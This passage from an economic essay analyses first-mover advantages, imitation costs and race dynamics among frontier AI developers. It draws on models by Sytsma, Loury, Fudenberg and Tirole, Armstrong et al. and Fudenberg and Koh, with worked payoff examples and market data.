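This advantage hasn't kept challengers out. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google had far more money and computing power than any start-up. Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that investors backed OpenAI and Anthropic anyway. A pioneer also trains many of the people best able to compete with it, and they can leave for reasons that money doesn't fix. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI because they disagreed with its increasingly commercial direction.

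The most important advantage may be using one model to develop the next. If the leader's best model helps its researchers write code and run experiments, they may finish the next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and think it could let a leader keep extending its lead as long as progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

Faster research doesn't necessarily make the lead longer. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and the follower gets a comparable model three months after the leader. In those three months the leader does work that would have taken six months before. The follower then doubles its speed and does the same work in three months. The lead is still three months, but the gap in capability is twice as large, so customers might pay more for the leader's model. The lead grows in months only if the follower's research speeds up less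 than the leader's did, for example because the follower has fewer chips for experiments.

### The argument that AI tends towards monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. For any quantities Q₁ and Q₂:

cost of (Q₁ + Q₂) in one firm < cost of Q₁ in one firm + cost of Q₂ in another

Railways are the usual example of a natural monopoly, because a second line along the same route costs nearly as much as the first. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable AI models also tends toward natural monopoly, but expected intense competition among weaker models. By 2024 they had seen many developers catch up with GPT-4, and their concern had shifted to "market tipping", in which firms compete at a loss for years until most give up and the survivors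 raise their prices.

In their essay, Goldstein and Salib argue mainly against two legal scholars, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, but they treat Vipra and Korinek's analysis as similar. Their arguments answer some of Vipra and Korinek's premises better than others.

| Why the market might concentrate | Goldstein and Salib's answer |
|---|---|
| Development costs a lot and serving costs little | Development is cheap relative to the market, and following is cheaper still |
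| One model can serve many industries | Customers have different tastes, so no single model suits everyone |
| Data from use improves the model | Models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, which hardly needs it |
| Users stay with what they know | Many may pay for two or more products |
| The leaders hold scarce chips and staff | They analyse those markets separately |
| Better models speed up research | None of their arguments against market power deals with this |

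The disagreement about development cost matters most. Goldstein and Salib put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of running OpenAI's models at $5 billion, against more than $10 billion of revenue. They conclude that fixed costs don't keep competitors out. But the $1 billion leaves out most of the cost of development, since OpenAI's R&D compute alone was on course to cost about $9 billion in 2025. If a newcomer had to spend anything like that, the cost would be a serious barrier.

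Whether the barrier gets worse depends on how fast the market grows. Korinek and Vipra point out that when the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, but that the market is growing too. Recently, revenue has grown faster than training costs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue rose nearly sixfold between the summers of 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. That is only one exceptional year, and costs could easily outgrow revenue if demand slowed.

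Goldstein and Salib argue that following is cheap, citing an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, waiting six months saves about 40 percent, and saving 90 percent takes more than two years. They also give an example of a much larger saving, comparing the final training runs of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, models released 21 months apart. They acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure excludes research, but reply that the research is now done and anyone can build on it. That reply is fair for V3, because DeepSeek published its methods, but the leading American developers reveal much less.

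Each further improvement in a model's capability takes a much larger increase in compute than the one before, so a follower that accepts a slightly worse model can save a great deal of money. If ten times the compute cuts a model's errors by 10 percent, a follower that tolerates 11 percent more errors needs only a tenth of the compute. This is a good argument for following where customers hardly notice the difference, but a weaker one for long tasks, where small errors accumulate.

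Goldstein and Salib's argument about data is stronger. Progress in reinforcement learning depends on how well engineers design the tasks and the software environments in which the model attempts them. Millions of ordinary conversations add little to that progress. They accept that data from use could become important again if developers start training models for work they can't simulate, such as an electrician's.

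Even if Goldstein and Salib are right on all these points, they have shown that several developers can survive, not that one couldn't do the work more cheaply. Competing developers still pay for a lot of the same research. Goldstein and Salib admit that this duplication is wasteful in a sense, but think the innovation from competition is worth more. For a company deciding whether to go first, it matters more that competitors can survive than that a single firm would be cheaper.

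They also describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and make a profit of about 1 percent, charging little more than the cost of running their models. Prices that low seem unlikely to repay the cost of developing the models. Elsewhere they argue that some temporary market power is useful because it rewards innovation, citing the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. If followers always catch up but take a few months, the pioneer gets a reward and customers don't pay high prices for long. That seems a more plausible description of an industry that keeps investing than the 2045 scenario.

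### How a lead could become permanent

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models in more detail how better AI feeds back into faster progress. The model has two competing economies, a leader and a follower, rather than two companies. Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work a person can do, that both sides can deploy it reliably, and that nobody loses control of it.

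The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead in AI quality, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in hardware. Better AI is worth using in more jobs. Wider use produces experience, which improves the AI. Better AI and wider use both raise the leader's income, some of which pays for more chips and data centres that allow still wider use. At every step, the follower reduces the lead by copying the leader's technology and catching up in using it.

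In the simplest case hardware is plentiful and the head start has ended. The two gaps then change as follows:

growth of technology gap = β × use gap − a × technology gap

growth of use gap = ρ × technology gap − b × use gap

β measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and ρ measures how strongly better technology increases use. The gaps in technology and use would close on their own at rates a and b. If both rates are positive, the lead fades when β × ρ is smaller than a × b and grows when it is larger.

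Suppose the technology gap would close at 15 percent a year and the use gap at 20 percent, so that a × b is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the leader eventually loses its advantage. If both are 0.2, the product is 0.04 and the advantage keeps growing. Whether the lead fades or grows depends on the strength of the feedback, not on the size of the initial lead.

A lead can become permanent in two other ways. If AI speeds up its own improvement by more than the follower can offset by copying, *a* becomes negative and the technology gap widens regardless of β and ρ. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. If hardware is scarce, the leader can use its higher income to buy more of it, learn more from using it, and become richer still.

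Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with randomly chosen values. In about 21 percent of them, the system tended back towards equality. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. The remaining 28 percent also count as growing dominance, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. Longer head starts made the 100-fold gap more common but hardly changed the share of runs that tended back towards equality.

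These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The value that determines whether AI speeds up its own improvement is spread evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it is positive in about 62 percent of the runs. Given the other ranges, all of those runs must diverge, and they account for 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. The upper end of the range rests on guesses, including one that a quarter of the gain from automated research stays with the leader. If followers copied nearly all of that gain, most of the dramatic results would disappear.

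For a lead to fade, knowledge has to spread quickly, and the leader has to learn little from wider use and be unable to turn extra income into much more hardware. These conditions are more useful than the percentages. The follower can also restrict the leader's chips and deployment, although timing matters. Sytsma tested restrictions that began when the leader's income was already five times the follower's. Among cases that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, medium restrictions prevented it in 67.5 percent of those without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 percent of those with one.

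The model probably exaggerates how easily one company could dominate another. In the model, a follower has to pay for hardware out of its own lower income, whereas a company like OpenAI can raise money from investors while making large losses. Companies in the same country also hire each other's staff and buy from the same suppliers. But automated research could widen the gap between two companies if the leader kept its best AI models to itself.

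### OpenAI's head start

OpenAI started about as well as any AI company could. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, introduced most people to chatbots, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. By the end of that year, products built on OpenAI's models took 69 percent of spending on generative AI (39 points through ChatGPT and 30 through Microsoft), compared with 7 percent for Google.

GPT-4's technical lead lasted about a year at most. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, scored 90.0 on a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving, against GPT-4's 90.1 (Korinek and Vipra, 2024, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*). Anthropic briefly took first place on the LMSYS leaderboard in March 2024. By September, 14 companies had models that ranked above the original GPT-4.

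By then OpenAI had improved its models and regained first place, but its lead had become very small. Korinek and Vipra calculate from the LMSYS scores that people would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 52 percent of the time, and to the fifth-ranked model, from Meta, 57 percent of the time. OpenAI could keep returning to the top of the ranking without offering most users a noticeably better product.

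OpenAI lost its technical lead much faster than it lost its customers. Korinek and Vipra found that it was still well ahead in users and revenue in September 2024, which they attribute to its having been first. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. OpenAI could also still raise enormous sums.

But Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's for the first time with a funding round in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By the third quarter Anthropic was ahead in revenue too.

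The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's most durable advantage was with consumers, while Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from businesses. Familiarity with ChatGPT at home helped OpenAI less when employers chose a model for writing software. OpenAI also secured chips early, but this didn't stop Anthropic, which could rent computing from Google and Amazon.

Going first may still have been the right choice for OpenAI. In 2022 it was a small company competing with Google, and if it had let Google release the first popular chatbot, it might never have had 900 million users or investors willing to cover its losses. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, but that shows only that going first didn't give OpenAI a permanent lead.

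### How markets reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices are another way to judge what a lead is worth, because investors should mark down the leaders' shares if a new competitor threatens their future profits. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share price changes over a window around the release of DeepSeek R1 and another around the release of Kimi K3, measuring each from the close on the first day to the close on the last.

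| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| Z.ai | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, but investors reacted only after they had seen how many people were using it and read outside analyses. Taboga thinks R1 mainly changed investors' view of costs. If a developer could train and run a good model so cheaply, the industry might need fewer chips, so Nvidia's shares fell most. But demand for chips kept growing, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

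Kimi K3 was good but not especially cheap. Investors learned that another company could sell a near-frontier model, and Z.ai and MiniMax, which sold similar models, had the heaviest losses. Z.ai, which had made the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived, lost more than a third of its market value in two trading days. The market values of Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open models, hardly changed. Taboga attributes this to their cloud services, other products and existing customers, which a competitor doesn't acquire by releasing a better model.

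On this account, a lead in model quality is worth little on its own once a competitor catches up, but much more to a company that can use it to sell other things. The results for Z.ai and Alibaba fit this account well. The American results fit it less well, because Alphabet and Meta have large businesses outside AI, but their shares fell further than the futures on OpenAI and Anthropic. Those futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, often with few buyers and sellers, so their prices may be a poor measure of what investors thought.

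Taboga presents the figures as descriptive and doesn't try to separate the effect of the models from other news. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also selling chip shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga chose the windows partly from commentary about when prices had moved, which makes large changes more likely to appear. He also developed his explanation after seeing which companies fell, so the same two events can't be used to test it.

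## When it pays to go first and when it pays to wait

A simple example with two firms shows how long a pioneer's lead has to be before going first is better than following.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two identical firms can develop the same model. One releases it first and sells it alone for L months. The other then releases a comparable model, and both sell until that generation is obsolete, T months after the first release. As before, the pioneer spends C on development and the follower kC, and monthly profit is M for the pioneer while alone and S for each firm afterwards. Ignoring interest:

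pioneer's payoff = ML + S(T − L) − C

follower's payoff = S(T − L) − kC

Both payoffs include S(T − L), so it drops out when we compare them. Leading beats following only if:

ML > (1 − k)C

Going first pays more than waiting only if the profit the pioneer earns alone exceeds the costs the follower avoids. Even if it doesn't, the pioneer can still make money, because it also earns S after the follower arrives.

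In an invented example, C is $10 billion, k is 0.2, M is $1.5 billion, S is $0.3 billion and T is 18 months. The follower avoids $8 billion of costs. The pioneer needs about 5.3 months alone to earn that much, but only about 3.8 months to make a profit.

| Lead | Pioneer's payoff | Follower's payoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −$1.0 billion | $2.5 billion | Nobody leads for profit alone |
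| 4.5 months | $0.8 billion | $2.05 billion | Each prefers that the other lead |
| 6 months | $2.6 billion | $1.6 billion | Each wants to be first |

With a three-month lead, the two firms together would make $1.5 billion, but neither will start because the pioneer would lose money. The project is profitable for the pair at any lead above 1.3 months, so a worthwhile model doesn't get built across a wide range of leads.

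With a lead of 4.5 months, either firm would rather lead than have nobody lead, but would much rather follow. Economists call this a war of attrition. Suppose a year's delay makes a payoff worth 10 percent less. A firm that waits a year gives up $80 million of the $0.8 billion payoff from leading, and gains $1.25 billion if the other firm goes first that year. It is willing to wait if it thinks the other has more than about a 6 percent chance of doing so. If each firm has that chance of going first each year, it will take nearly eight years on average before either starts. Real delays should be much shorter, because costs fall while the firms wait.

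If the first firm to release gets a six-month lead, both firms want to be first, but they can't both be. If each spends $10 billion and they release on the same day, neither ever sells alone and each loses $4.6 billion.

The evidence on k and L is too imprecise to show which of these outcomes applies to frontier AI. If k is between 0.1 and 0.5 and leads last two to seven months, a pioneer with a $10 billion development cost needs an M between $0.7 billion and $4.5 billion. Anthropic earned roughly $1.5 billion a month before research costs in the first half of 2026. That is within the range, but the company was selling several models and had competitors for most of them.

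A high k can also keep the follower out. If the pioneer has a 4.5-month lead, the follower can collect only about $4 billion of profit. If k were 0.5, the follower would have to spend $5 billion to get it, so it would stay out and the pioneer would make $17 billion by selling alone for all 18 months.

### Why firms may invent too little

The three-month case is an example of a problem that Arrow traced to the nature of information. Invention produces information, and in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) he gave three reasons why private firms would pay for too little invention.

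Research is risky because nobody can be sure what it will find. Firms can't fully insure themselves against failure, because that insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed. A large company can partly insure itself by running many projects that are each small relative to its revenue, but this works badly for a developer that puts much of its budget into a single generation of models.

Inventors can't keep most of the value of what they discover. Anyone who buys the information can reproduce it for almost nothing, using it in a product reveals part of it, and employees take it with them to other firms. The information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what it's worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay.

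Arrow called the remaining reason increasing returns in use. A discovery costs the same whether one factory uses it or a thousand do, and passing it on costs very little. The efficient price of an existing discovery is therefore close to zero, but at that price nobody makes money by discovering things.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research. Suppose one inventor finds that a metal resists heat, and this prompts another to test related metals. The second inventor has used the first's discovery, but a patent system that charged for every such use would be impossibly complicated. A finding about how to train models is similar, because later developers can build on it without copying any particular product.

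Arrow also argued that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a newcomer, because the new product replaces profits that the monopolist already earns. A protected developer making $0.5 billion a month from its old model would gain only $1 billion a month from a new one that earned $1.5 billion. But Arrow assumed that nobody could challenge the monopolist. AI seems closer to a market where a competitor's new model would wipe out the old model's profits anyway, so an established developer can't protect them by waiting.

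### Why firms may spend too much on a race

Economists later found that competition can also produce too much research. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms that each decide once how much to spend. A firm that spends more is likely to finish sooner, but the date still depends partly on luck, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. When more firms compete, each spends less, but the discovery arrives earlier on average because there are more attempts.

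This model has two kinds of waste. Each firm spends more than would be best for the group because it ignores how its own progress lowers the other firms' chances of winning. Too many firms also take part. If very small research efforts are inefficient, firms keep entering until the expected profit is gone. As a simplified example, suppose the prize is worth $12 billion and each firm must spend $2 billion for an equal chance at it. One firm alone would make a profit of $10 billion, but others have a reason to join until six firms are spending a total of $12 billion to win $12 billion.

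Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can push innovation beyond what is best for society. In their model, firms may do research too fast and take too little risk. Unlike Arrow, who assumed that an inventor could charge competing producers a royalty, they found that competition in the existing product market reduces innovation in their model compared with monopoly.

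The race models and Arrow's argument about spillovers differ mostly in what happens to the losers. In Loury's model, a firm that finishes second gets nothing, so it has no reason to wait. In Arrow's argument, other firms can use what an inventor discovers. In frontier AI, followers learn from pioneers and sell their own models, but they miss the profits that come from being ahead. A developer could easily spend too much on releasing a model a month early and too little on research that its competitors would soon learn about.

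### How competition uses up the gain from being first

Firms can also waste money by starting too early. Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) studied two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper to install over time. A firm that waits gives up profit but pays less. In her model, the firms commit to their adoption dates in advance, and the first to adopt ends up better off.

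Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, dropped the assumption that firms can commit to an adoption date. Hoppe (2002) explains the reasoning in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*. If June is the most profitable time to go first and one firm plans to adopt then, the other can take the lead by adopting at the end of May. Knowing this, the first firm would choose mid-May, and so on. The earlier they adopt, the more they pay. The process stops at the date when leading is no better than following, so the firms end up with equal payoffs, even though both would have liked to lead in June.

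The same thing can happen in the six-month case if developers can spend more to finish sooner, for example by renting computing at short notice. Each would pay extra to be first as long as leading was more profitable than following. The pressure to spend more stops when C reaches $11.25 billion, where ML equals (1 − k)C. The pioneer and the follower then make $1.35 billion each. Their combined profit has dropped from $4.2 billion to $2.7 billion because they spent the difference on finishing sooner.

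Fudenberg and Tirole showed that payoffs become equal with two firms, but not necessarily with more. They also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt together later. Hoppe describes another exception, from a 1992 paper by Hendricks, in which firms that are unsure how capable their competitor is rush less and keep some of the gain.

There isn't much evidence on how often real firms behave like this. Hoppe cites a study by Genesove of American newspapers in the 1960s. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt offset printing, which suggests that competition had led newspapers to adopt it sooner. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that the timing of firms' adoption depended on how many others had already adopted them.

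The cost of imitation can decide whether firms race or wait. In *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014) modelled two firms entering a growing market. They found that cheap imitation leads to a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to enter first, while expensive imitation leads to a race. The firms do best at an intermediate imitation cost, where they neither hurry nor stall. In the example with a 4.5-month lead, that cost is k = 0.325.

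Billette de Villemeur and colleagues compare drugs with vaccines. Without patents, other companies can copy most drugs cheaply. Vaccines are much harder to copy because the difficulty is often in production details that the finished product doesn't reveal. In this respect, post-training on copied answers looks more like copying a drug, and pre-training looks more like copying a vaccine.

### Cheaper computing as a reason to wait

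Even a developer without competitors might want to wait, because the same money will buy more computing next year and better algorithms will get more out of it. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used this to work out how long a training run should last. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and buys its chips when the run starts:

total computing = computing power the budget buys at the start × time left until the deadline

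Starting a training run later allows the use of better chips but leaves less time to use them before the deadline. If computing per dollar grows at a continuous rate h, the run does the most total computing when it lasts 1/h. A longer run does less than one that starts later on better chips.

Based only on improvements in chips, which doubled computing per dollar about every two and a half years, the limit was 3.6 years. Accounting for better algorithms reduced it to 1.2 years, because a developer usually has to settle on its methods before it starts. Accounting for growing budgets as well reduced it to 6.5 months. But a developer that can add new chips during a run doesn't have to wait for a bigger budget, and a later addition to the article puts the limit in that case at 10.2 months.

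Epoch AI has since updated the estimate of the best length for a training run to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. Suppose a developer has two years until its deadline. If it starts now, it gets 24 months of training on today's chips with today's methods. If it waits and trains for only the last 8.6 months, it gets the equivalent of 52 such months. If it trains for only the last three months, it gets about 35.

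At those rates the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every six months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates for algorithms alone, with halving times of six to eight months. If the whole $10 billion in the two-firm example fell at Epoch AI's combined rate, a month's delay would save the pioneer $1.1 billion. But the pioneer would lose a month of selling alone, worth $1.5 billion, assuming the follower's release date and the end of the generation stayed the same. So this pioneer shouldn't wait, especially since the calculation exaggerates the saving by treating staff as if they got cheaper too.

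Much of that saving also depends on other firms not waiting, because the leading developers do a large part of the work of discovering better algorithms. Improvements in chips alone would save only $0.25 billion a month. A firm that waits for better algorithms is often waiting for its competitors to pay for them, and if every firm waited, the algorithms would improve more slowly.

Developers don't seem to have planned their training this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 mentorship project with Epoch AI, examined 95 past runs. The chips were on average two and a half years old at the time, which roughly doubled the cost of computing. Most runs were also too short for a delay of a few weeks to bring a new generation of chips. None lasted longer than six months, which is within most of the limits that Sevilla and colleagues calculated, but developers had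 evidently chosen the lengths for other reasons.

In a comment on the article, an Epoch AI staff member defends the limit as an upper bound but says developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. In the example, a shorter L represents that loss.

### Uncertain success and more than one follower

The two-firm example assumes that the pioneer's model works. Suppose instead that it works with probability p, and that the follower spends nothing until it knows the result. The pioneer pays C either way, so leading beats following only if:

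pML > (1 − pk)C

With a six-month lead, this fails as soon as p drops below about 91 percent, so a fairly small chance of failure is enough to turn the race into a waiting game. Hoppe found the same switch in her model, along with the odd result that both firms can benefit from worse odds. Here too, each firm expects to make about $1.45 billion when p is 91 percent, compared with $1.35 billion when success is certain and both rush to be first, because rushing no longer gains them anything.

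A follower in AI can rarely wait to see how the pioneer's work turns out. If it starts before the pioneer's release, it shares some of the risk.

Leading is less attractive when several firms follow. If firms keep entering as long as following is profitable, S falls until S(T − L) just covers a follower's cost, kC. The pioneer's payoff is then ML − (1 − k)C, so it makes money only if its lead is longer than 5.3 months. With a lead of 4.5 months, it would lose $1.25 billion instead of making $0.8 billion, so no firm would choose to go first.

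More followers also tend to shorten the lead, because it ends as soon as one of them catches up. If each of five followers independently has a 20 percent chance of catching up within three months, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will.

### Later generations and other motives

A pioneer may come out of one generation better prepared for the next, with more experienced staff, better tools or more loyal customers. If that advantage over a follower is worth V, leading beats following when ML + V is greater than (1 − k)C. In the three-month case, V must be at least $1 billion for the pioneer to break even and more than $3.5 billion for leading to beat following.

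V could be very large if a small lead were enough to make competitors give up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can do this if the firm behind can't leapfrog the leader. AI developers have leapfrogged each other often, so a pioneer probably shouldn't count on driving anyone out. But a firm that always follows and does little research may lose the ability to understand and use what others discover, which would raise its k.

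Developers also go first for reasons other than profit. Arrow pointed out that universities, government and private individuals did most basic research, and that many of the people who did it or paid for it weren't mainly after money. The founders of an AI company may want influence over how the technology develops, and Google may want to protect its search business. If such reasons make being first worth an extra $2 billion to a developer, the lead it needs in the example drops from 5.3 months to 4. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows, in a model without development costs, that fear of a disaster that would hurt every developer can discourage developers from going first.

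### A follower that doesn't need a pioneer

In the three-month case neither firm leads, but the stalemate may not last. Leading becomes profitable once C falls below $9 billion. If C consisted entirely of spending on computing, better chips alone would lower it that far in about four months. Either firm could then develop the model without learning anything from the other.

Firms that develop similar models in parallel have less to gain from waiting than a k of 0.2 implies. The earlier limit on k means that a follower that learns only from the finished product saves at most L ÷ D of the cost, where D is the development time in months. A longer lead then helps the follower as well as the pioneer, because each extra month gives the follower another month of cheaper research. The length of the lead cancels out, and leading is sure to beat following if:

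M > C ÷ D

If development takes twelve months, C ÷ D is about $0.83 billion a month, well below the $1.5 billion a month that the pioneer earns alone. Leading is therefore better than following, however short the lead, although the pioneer still loses money if its lead is under 3.8 months. With a three-month lead, the pioneer loses $1 billion, but the follower loses at least $3 billion because k can't be lower than 0.75.

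## Why these incentives can produce a race or mutual restraint

If leads are short and imitation is cheap, AI companies might hold back because going first isn't profitable, or hurry because any lead they have will soon end. Both conclusions seem to follow from the same facts, so it helps to write out the arguments and see where they differ.

### Two arguments from the same facts

The free-riding argument goes like this:

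1. A new capability costs the pioneer C, and a follower can match it for a fraction k of that.
2. The follower arrives within months, so the pioneer has little time to sell alone.
3. The follower therefore saves more than the pioneer gains, and each company would rather follow.
4. A company that waits can still enter later and make a reasonable profit.
5. So companies put off expensive work at the frontier, and capabilities advance more slowly.

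The short-lead argument goes like this:

1. A developer earns far more while its model is ahead than after competitors match it.
2. Competitors are already building comparable models and will release them soon, whatever the leader does.
3. The leader has already promised to pay for most of its chips and data centres, so slowing down saves little.
4. A developer that falls behind loses customers, staff and investors that it can't easily win back.
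5. So the leader releases as early as it can, and starts paying for the next model before the current one has earned much.

The arguments for a race and for restraint both involve short leads, but they differ mainly over whether a delay by the leader also delays everyone else. In the earlier example, the pioneer spends $10 billion and earns $1.5 billion a month while it is alone on the market. If its competitor will release on a fixed date, each month of delay costs the pioneer $1.5 billion. But if the competitor has to study the pioneer's model first, a one-month delay by the pioneer also delays the competitor by a month. The lead stays the same length, and the pioneer loses little more than a month's interest as long as the model generation also ends a month later.

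The arguments also differ on how much a company saves by waiting. In the same example, with k at 0.2 and a three-month lead, following beat leading by $3.5 billion. Suppose instead that both firms have signed contracts for $8 billion of computing and must pay whether they use it or not. Leading brings in $9 billion and costs another $2 billion, leaving $7 billion. Following brings in $4.5 billion and needs no further spending, because the computing already bought covers the follower's development. Leading is now better by $2.5 billion, though neither k nor the lead has changed. This assumes that the follower's spare computing sits unused. If the follower could earn more than $2.5 billion by serving customers with it, following would again be better.

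The remaining conflict is over what happens to a company that falls behind. Followers can clearly make money, but Z.ai's shares fell after Kimi K3 came out, which suggests that a company may not stay comfortably in second place long enough to plan around it.

For the leading American developers and the current generation of models, the short-lead argument seems closer to the truth. Followers must start work before they see the model they are trying to match, and Anthropic, at least, has large computing contracts that it can't cancel. The free-riding argument fits better where a discovery stays useful for years and spreads easily, or where a company has decided to stay a generation behind. A developer could both rush its releases and neglect research that leads to such discoveries.

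The free-riding argument is also less robust than the short-lead argument. Free-riding slows the frontier only if every capable company waits, and a single company with another reason to go first would end the wait. The short-lead argument requires only two companies that each expect the other to continue.

The incentives discussed so far are all financial. If more capable AI could also cause a disaster that hurts every developer, a company has another reason to slow down. Economists have built several models of whether that reason is strong enough to make it do so.

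### The first model of a dangerous race

The formal work starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much teams dislike losing to each other. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

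When the teams know each other's skill, the best team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead:

winner's safety = lead in skill ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety level can be only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the winner were any more careful, the team behind would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake it. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. The short-lead argument about release dates thus applies to safety as well.

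More teams usually raise the chance of disaster. Suppose skill varies between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1. If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also raises the risk. When everyone's skill is public, the figures rise to 67 and 83 percent, because teams with similar skill learn how closely matched they are.

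The teams choose their levels of safety once, all at the same time, so they can't slow down because a competitor has slowed down, or punish one that speeds up. They also pay nothing to take part, so the free-riding argument doesn't apply.

### When two firms choose to race or to pace

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that respond to each other. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

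Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Racing means that both develop at full speed forever. Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up, which in this model means advancing at speed g along the threshold.

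The simplest version has a constant hazard, λ, whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Let r be the discount rate. If both firms start level at the threshold with a yearly profit of 1, the value of each firm is:

value if both pace = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

value if both race = 1 ÷ (r − α + β + λ)

When both firms race, their profits grow faster, at α − β instead of g(α − β), but the hazard reduces the value of future profits as a higher discount rate would. Suppose r is 0.10 a year, α − β is 0.05 and g is 0.4.

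| Yearly hazard, λ | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Better for the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 12.5 | No difference |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 12.5 | Pacing |

The table compares joint outcomes, in which both firms do the same thing. That isn't the whole condition for an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing only its own. A firm that slows down on its own gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down too, it gets (1 − g)β of that back, because the rival takes less of its business. For a constant hazard, this gives three regions:

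| Hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

If α is 0.10 and β is 0.05, the cutoffs are 0.03 and 0.06, so a hazard of 0.05 falls in the middle region. Each firm would be worth 25 percent more if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does best to race as well. If it slowed down, the rival would still advance the frontier, so the firm would lose business and soon face the same danger.

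People who favour racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The middle region supports that objection, because a firm there has no reason to race if its rival will pace for as long as it does. Whether the firms race therefore depends on what each expects the other to do.

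Where the hazard is low, the firms face no dilemma because they are better off racing, but even a yearly hazard of 0.02 adds up to an 18 percent chance of disaster over ten years. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

Even firms that trust each other may not pace if safety is already far behind. With a hazard of 0.05 and the other numbers as before, two evenly matched firms would pause together for up to about 3.7 years to let the threshold catch up. If it took longer, both would do better to keep racing, because they would face danger throughout the pause and their profits wouldn't grow.

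These rates are all illustrative. The formulas work only if r is larger than α − β, since otherwise the value of racing without any hazard would be infinite. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so the model can include growth like today's only if it soon slows.

### What development costs would change

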